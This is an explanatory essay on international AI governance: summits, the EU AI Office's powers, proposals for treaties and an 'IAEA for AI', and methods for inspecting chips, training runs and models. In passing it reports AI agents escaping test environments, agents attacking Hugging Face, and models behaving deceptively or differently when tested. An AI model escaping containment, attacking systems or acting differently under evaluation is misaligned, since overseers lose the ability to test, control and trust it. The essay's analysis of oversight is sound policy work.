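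The AI summits have had more visible effects, although they can't bind anyone. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England led several governments to set up AI safety institutes. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published theirs, so the promise changed little for them. Meta, Amazon and xAI published theirs afterwards, probably in part because of the summit. But each company sets its own limits and can rewrite them.

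Governments then lost interest in safety as the theme. Chesterman recalls that the 2025 summit in Paris replaced "safety" with "action" and seemed to many attendees like a trade show for AI. About 60 states supported its closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name that year and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*). The British institute replaced "safety" with "security" but continued to examine dangerous abilities, so a new name needn't mean less testing. The theme of the fourth summit, held in India in February 2026, was AI's impact.

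In October 2023 the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, through the Hiroshima process it had begun that year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, began collecting reports from companies on how they follow the code, and twenty organizations had reported by late 2025. Nobody checks the reports independently, and a company can report what it already does without changing its behaviour. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* includes the process among many initiatives that produce guidance faster than anyone puts it into practice.

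### The AI Office has authority but little access

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order corrections (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide sales, whichever is higher. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

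The office sent its first binding requests in late August. In some, it asked developers of leading models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). None of the global bodies can oblige companies to answer.

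On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. The companies must report serious incidents and had done so. But the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said her staff still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Fines for hiding incidents therefore can't ensure that every incident is reported, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

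Testing capacity and legal authority are separate needs in AI too, and so far no international body has both. By May the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access, while the British institute had already tested it (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*). Britain had skilled testers but no legal right to the model. The EU was about to gain that right but still had to build secure places for testing.

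### Can laws with foreign reach replace a global body?

The EU applies its digital laws to companies wherever they are based. In July 2026, it fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million for doing too little to stop sales of illegal products, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Such laws work somewhat like the Montreal Protocol's trade measures because they make access to a large market depend on following the rules.

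The value of the market limits this pressure. Suppose European sales are worth 5 to a company. It will accept a safeguard that costs it 2, and if it sells the same model everywhere, the rest of the world gets the safeguard too. But if the rule would delay a model by several months and cost the company 8 in its race with competitors, it is better off keeping the model out of Europe. It can also install a safeguard only in the European version.

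Such laws don't cover some of the most serious hazards. The AI Act excludes military systems, and most of its duties apply to models on the European market, not to models a developer uses only internally. The EU also can't assure China that the United States will hold back, or assure the United States that China will.

A government can repeal its own laws without other countries' agreement. In January 2025 the United States announced limits on how many advanced AI chips companies could sell to most of the world, and in May it revoked them (Silicon UK's *US Revokes Biden-Era AI Export Rule*). The United States is now pressuring the EU over its digital rules, and the EU has postponed part of the AI Act until December 2027 and August 2028.

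Laws that apply abroad can do much to curb careless companies and commercial misuse, but they can't settle a conflict between rival governments. Countries outside the jurisdiction that passes these laws also have no vote on them.

### Who has altered or delayed a model?

Companies have changed or held back models several times, but an international body has never made the decision. OpenAI fixed its agent after tests by a national institute, and later paused some training after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. The American government imposed the largest restriction earlier in 2026, when it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreigners, as NDTV Profit reports.

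The international bodies may still have contributed indirectly. There might be fewer government testers without the Bletchley summit, and shared methods may help testers find more flaws. Researchers could measure the network's effect, rather than just its output of meetings and joint papers, by comparing how many flaws its members found, and how many of those flaws developers fixed, before and after the members adopted a joint method.

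### Six proposals

The many proposals for stronger AI institutions differ in which obstacle to cooperation they would remove, and each would work only if some other obstacle is small.

| Proposal | What it would change | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A panel like the IPCC | Uncertainty | Governments would want compatible things if they agreed on the facts |
| An "IAEA for AI" | Authority, above all the right to inspect | States will admit inspectors and act on what they find |
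| A conditional safety treaty | Malignancy, by letting each side stop only if others do | Everyone trusts the test that triggers it |
| Chip-based controls | Capacity, through power over something AI developers need | Few companies can make the chips, and dangerous AI needs many of them |
| A joint laboratory | Malignancy, by replacing a race with a shared project | Rivals will share the results, and no one races outside |
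| Overlapping bodies | Capacity, through more places to cooperate | States want to cooperate and won't just pick the weakest rules |

The UN panel is already a version of the first proposal. Better knowledge would help most if governments underestimate the danger. In the earlier example of two countries racing to develop AI, each would hold back on its own if it believed that hurrying added more than 8 percentage points to the risk of disaster. A trusted panel could therefore stop the race if hurrying added 10 points and governments believed it added 5. But if it really added only 5, both countries would keep hurrying even if they knew the exact figure.

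An "IAEA for AI" can mean anything from a forum for technical standards to an agency with inspectors. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a body closer to the forum. It would set standards for containing AI models with hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The scientists also wanted developers to keep such models off outside networks at first.

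The registry looks like the most achievable part of this proposal. The AI Act already requires incident reports, and Rozen reports in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* that Trump's new AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents. A shared registry could combine what the two governments learn. It would also give a count of near misses, if companies reported them consistently.

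Under a conditional safety treaty, states would agree now to pause development if tests later showed a specified danger. Because the pause is conditional, the treaty is easier to sign. Suppose hurrying is worth 8 to a country, as before, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that the tests will trigger a pause. By signing, it gives up an expected value of only 0.8. But once the tests trigger the pause, it must give up the full 8, and the temptation to cheat returns. The treaty would reassure a government that fears stopping alone, though it would do much less to restrain one that wants to get ahead while its rival stops. A vague trigger would make things worse, because a country that was behind could always dispute the test.

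Chips give governments unusual power over AI because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only one Dutch company, ASML, can supply. Governments can make cooperation safer by tracking chips to verify an agreement that both sides accept. Denying chips to a rival may slow it down but also give it a reason to build its own supply and distrust later offers. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) argues that controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. Chinese institutions led this work and have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the concern that controls encourage new suppliers is reasonable.

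Supporters of a joint laboratory usually take CERN, the European centre for particle physics, as their model. If rivals developed the most powerful AI together, neither would need to fear that the other was ahead. The Baruch Plan had a similar aim for nuclear energy and failed. To match what a leading AI company spends, a joint laboratory would also need far more than CERN's yearly budget of a little over a billion Swiss francs. Unless states also stopped private laboratories from racing, the joint laboratory would only add another competitor. Chesterman recalls that when the UN discussed AI institutions in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

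The last proposal is the closest to what exists. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman reviews, sees advantages in overlapping bodies because they can try different approaches and learn from one another. Chesterman considers this optimistic because the states and companies involved have different incentives and no common plan. Coverage is also uneven. In 2024 the UN found that seven rich countries belonged to all seven of the major AI initiatives it examined, while about a hundred states belonged to none.

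China has proposed a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to draw up a single set of standards for the most advanced AI. Overlap between international bodies is useful when one is blocked and another can go ahead, but it also lets a government that dislikes strict rules choose whichever body requires the least.

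### What inspectors would have to check

If states agreed to ban training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations without an outside safety review, inspectors would have to check chips, data centres, training runs and finished models, each with a different method.

**Chips.** A registry could record every advanced chip from the factory to the data centre. Inspectors could also check that a chip is where its owner claims by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be at most 200 km away. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

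Small errors in the registry would matter, as small accounting errors do in a plutonium plant. If the world had 10 million advanced chips, losing track of 1% would leave 100,000 unaccounted for. Whether that is dangerous depends on how many chips a forbidden run needs.

**Data centres.** Suppose one chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and training uses 40% of that. The number of chips needed to finish in 100 days is then

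10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 100 × 86,400) ≈ 29,000

The missing 100,000 chips would be enough for three such runs at once. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, 29,000 chips might use about 43 megawatts. A site that size needs a large power connection and cooling equipment, which can be detected through satellite images and electricity records. Inspectors could then visit to find out what the chips are being used for.

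A developer could save copies of a model at regular intervals during training, together with the data used between them. Inspectors would pick some of these intervals at random and repeat the calculations to check whether one saved copy leads to the next. If the developer has falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 45 of them gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). This works only for runs that inspectors know about, so they would miss a secret run on unregistered chips, as the IAEA missed Iraq's undeclared uranium programme.

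**Models.** Inspectors would test the finished model for dangerous abilities. They could also compute a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model, and later use it to check that the company is using the version they tested. The test is the weak point because, although inspectors can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, failing to find one may only mean that they asked in the wrong way. According to Xinhua, Bengio says there is growing evidence that AI systems behave deceptively. If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, a good result may be weak evidence that it is safe.

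### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in that both are physical, difficult to make and available from few suppliers. The models that developers train on these chips resemble uranium much less.

Inspectors can weigh a country's plutonium every year, but they can't count the copies of an AI model once it has leaked. Anyone with access to a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it works, can copy them in minutes, which no state can do with plutonium. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each needs one byte, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive.

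The danger threshold also falls over time, because AI researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. The IAEA has used the figure of 8 kg of plutonium for decades because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. If the computing needed for an AI system falls to a third every year, the run that took 29,000 chips would take about 1,100 after three years and use less than 2 megawatts, so it could fit in an ordinary commercial building. States would have to keep lowering the limit, and every reduction would bring more harmless work under inspection. Maas proposes regulating AI systems by what they can do instead. He doubts that banning techniques would work, because many also have harmless uses or can't be tied to a clear harm. But rules about abilities rely more on the tests used to measure them.

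AI inspectors would also have to inspect the countries and companies leading in AI, whereas inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly visit countries that have given up nuclear weapons. The superpowers' later missile treaties are a closer parallel, but they took decades of Cold War to negotiate.

Inspections could also be more dangerous to the inspected side for AI than for missiles. An inspector who visits a missile base learns where it is, but one who can copy an AI model could steal the whole product. In the earlier example of the trade-off between transparency and security, agreement became possible when inspections exposed less. For AI, that might mean running tests on the developer's premises and letting only the results leave. Both sides would have to trust the equipment, and no rival governments have yet tried this for advanced AI.

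Some agreements don't need such a system. States could exchange incident reports or testing methods without inspectors. A limit on how fast each side develops AI would need nearly everything described here, and states would have the most reason to break that kind of limit.

### The case against international AI bodies

The simplest criticism of these bodies is that they only talk, which so far is mostly true of the UN Dialogue and the Council of Europe convention. The best reply is that talks can prepare rules that governments need later, as the voluntary nuclear guidelines of 1984 and 1985 did before Chernobyl. This defence holds only if the bodies are now drafting something usable, such as a common incident form or a standard test, because another general declaration would not help much in an emergency.

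Other critics fear that a strong body would be worse than a weak one. An agency that decides who may train advanced AI would have enormous power, and it could protect the companies and countries already in the lead. States can reduce this danger by limiting the agency to a few specified hazards and giving developing countries a real vote, as the ozone regime's fund does. Some danger would remain, because any body strong enough to stop a dangerous project could also stop a harmless competitor.

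Some officials think regional and national laws are enough. In October, Virkkunen told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems, according to Report. She may be right about the legal powers, but four weeks later her office was still asking two American companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.
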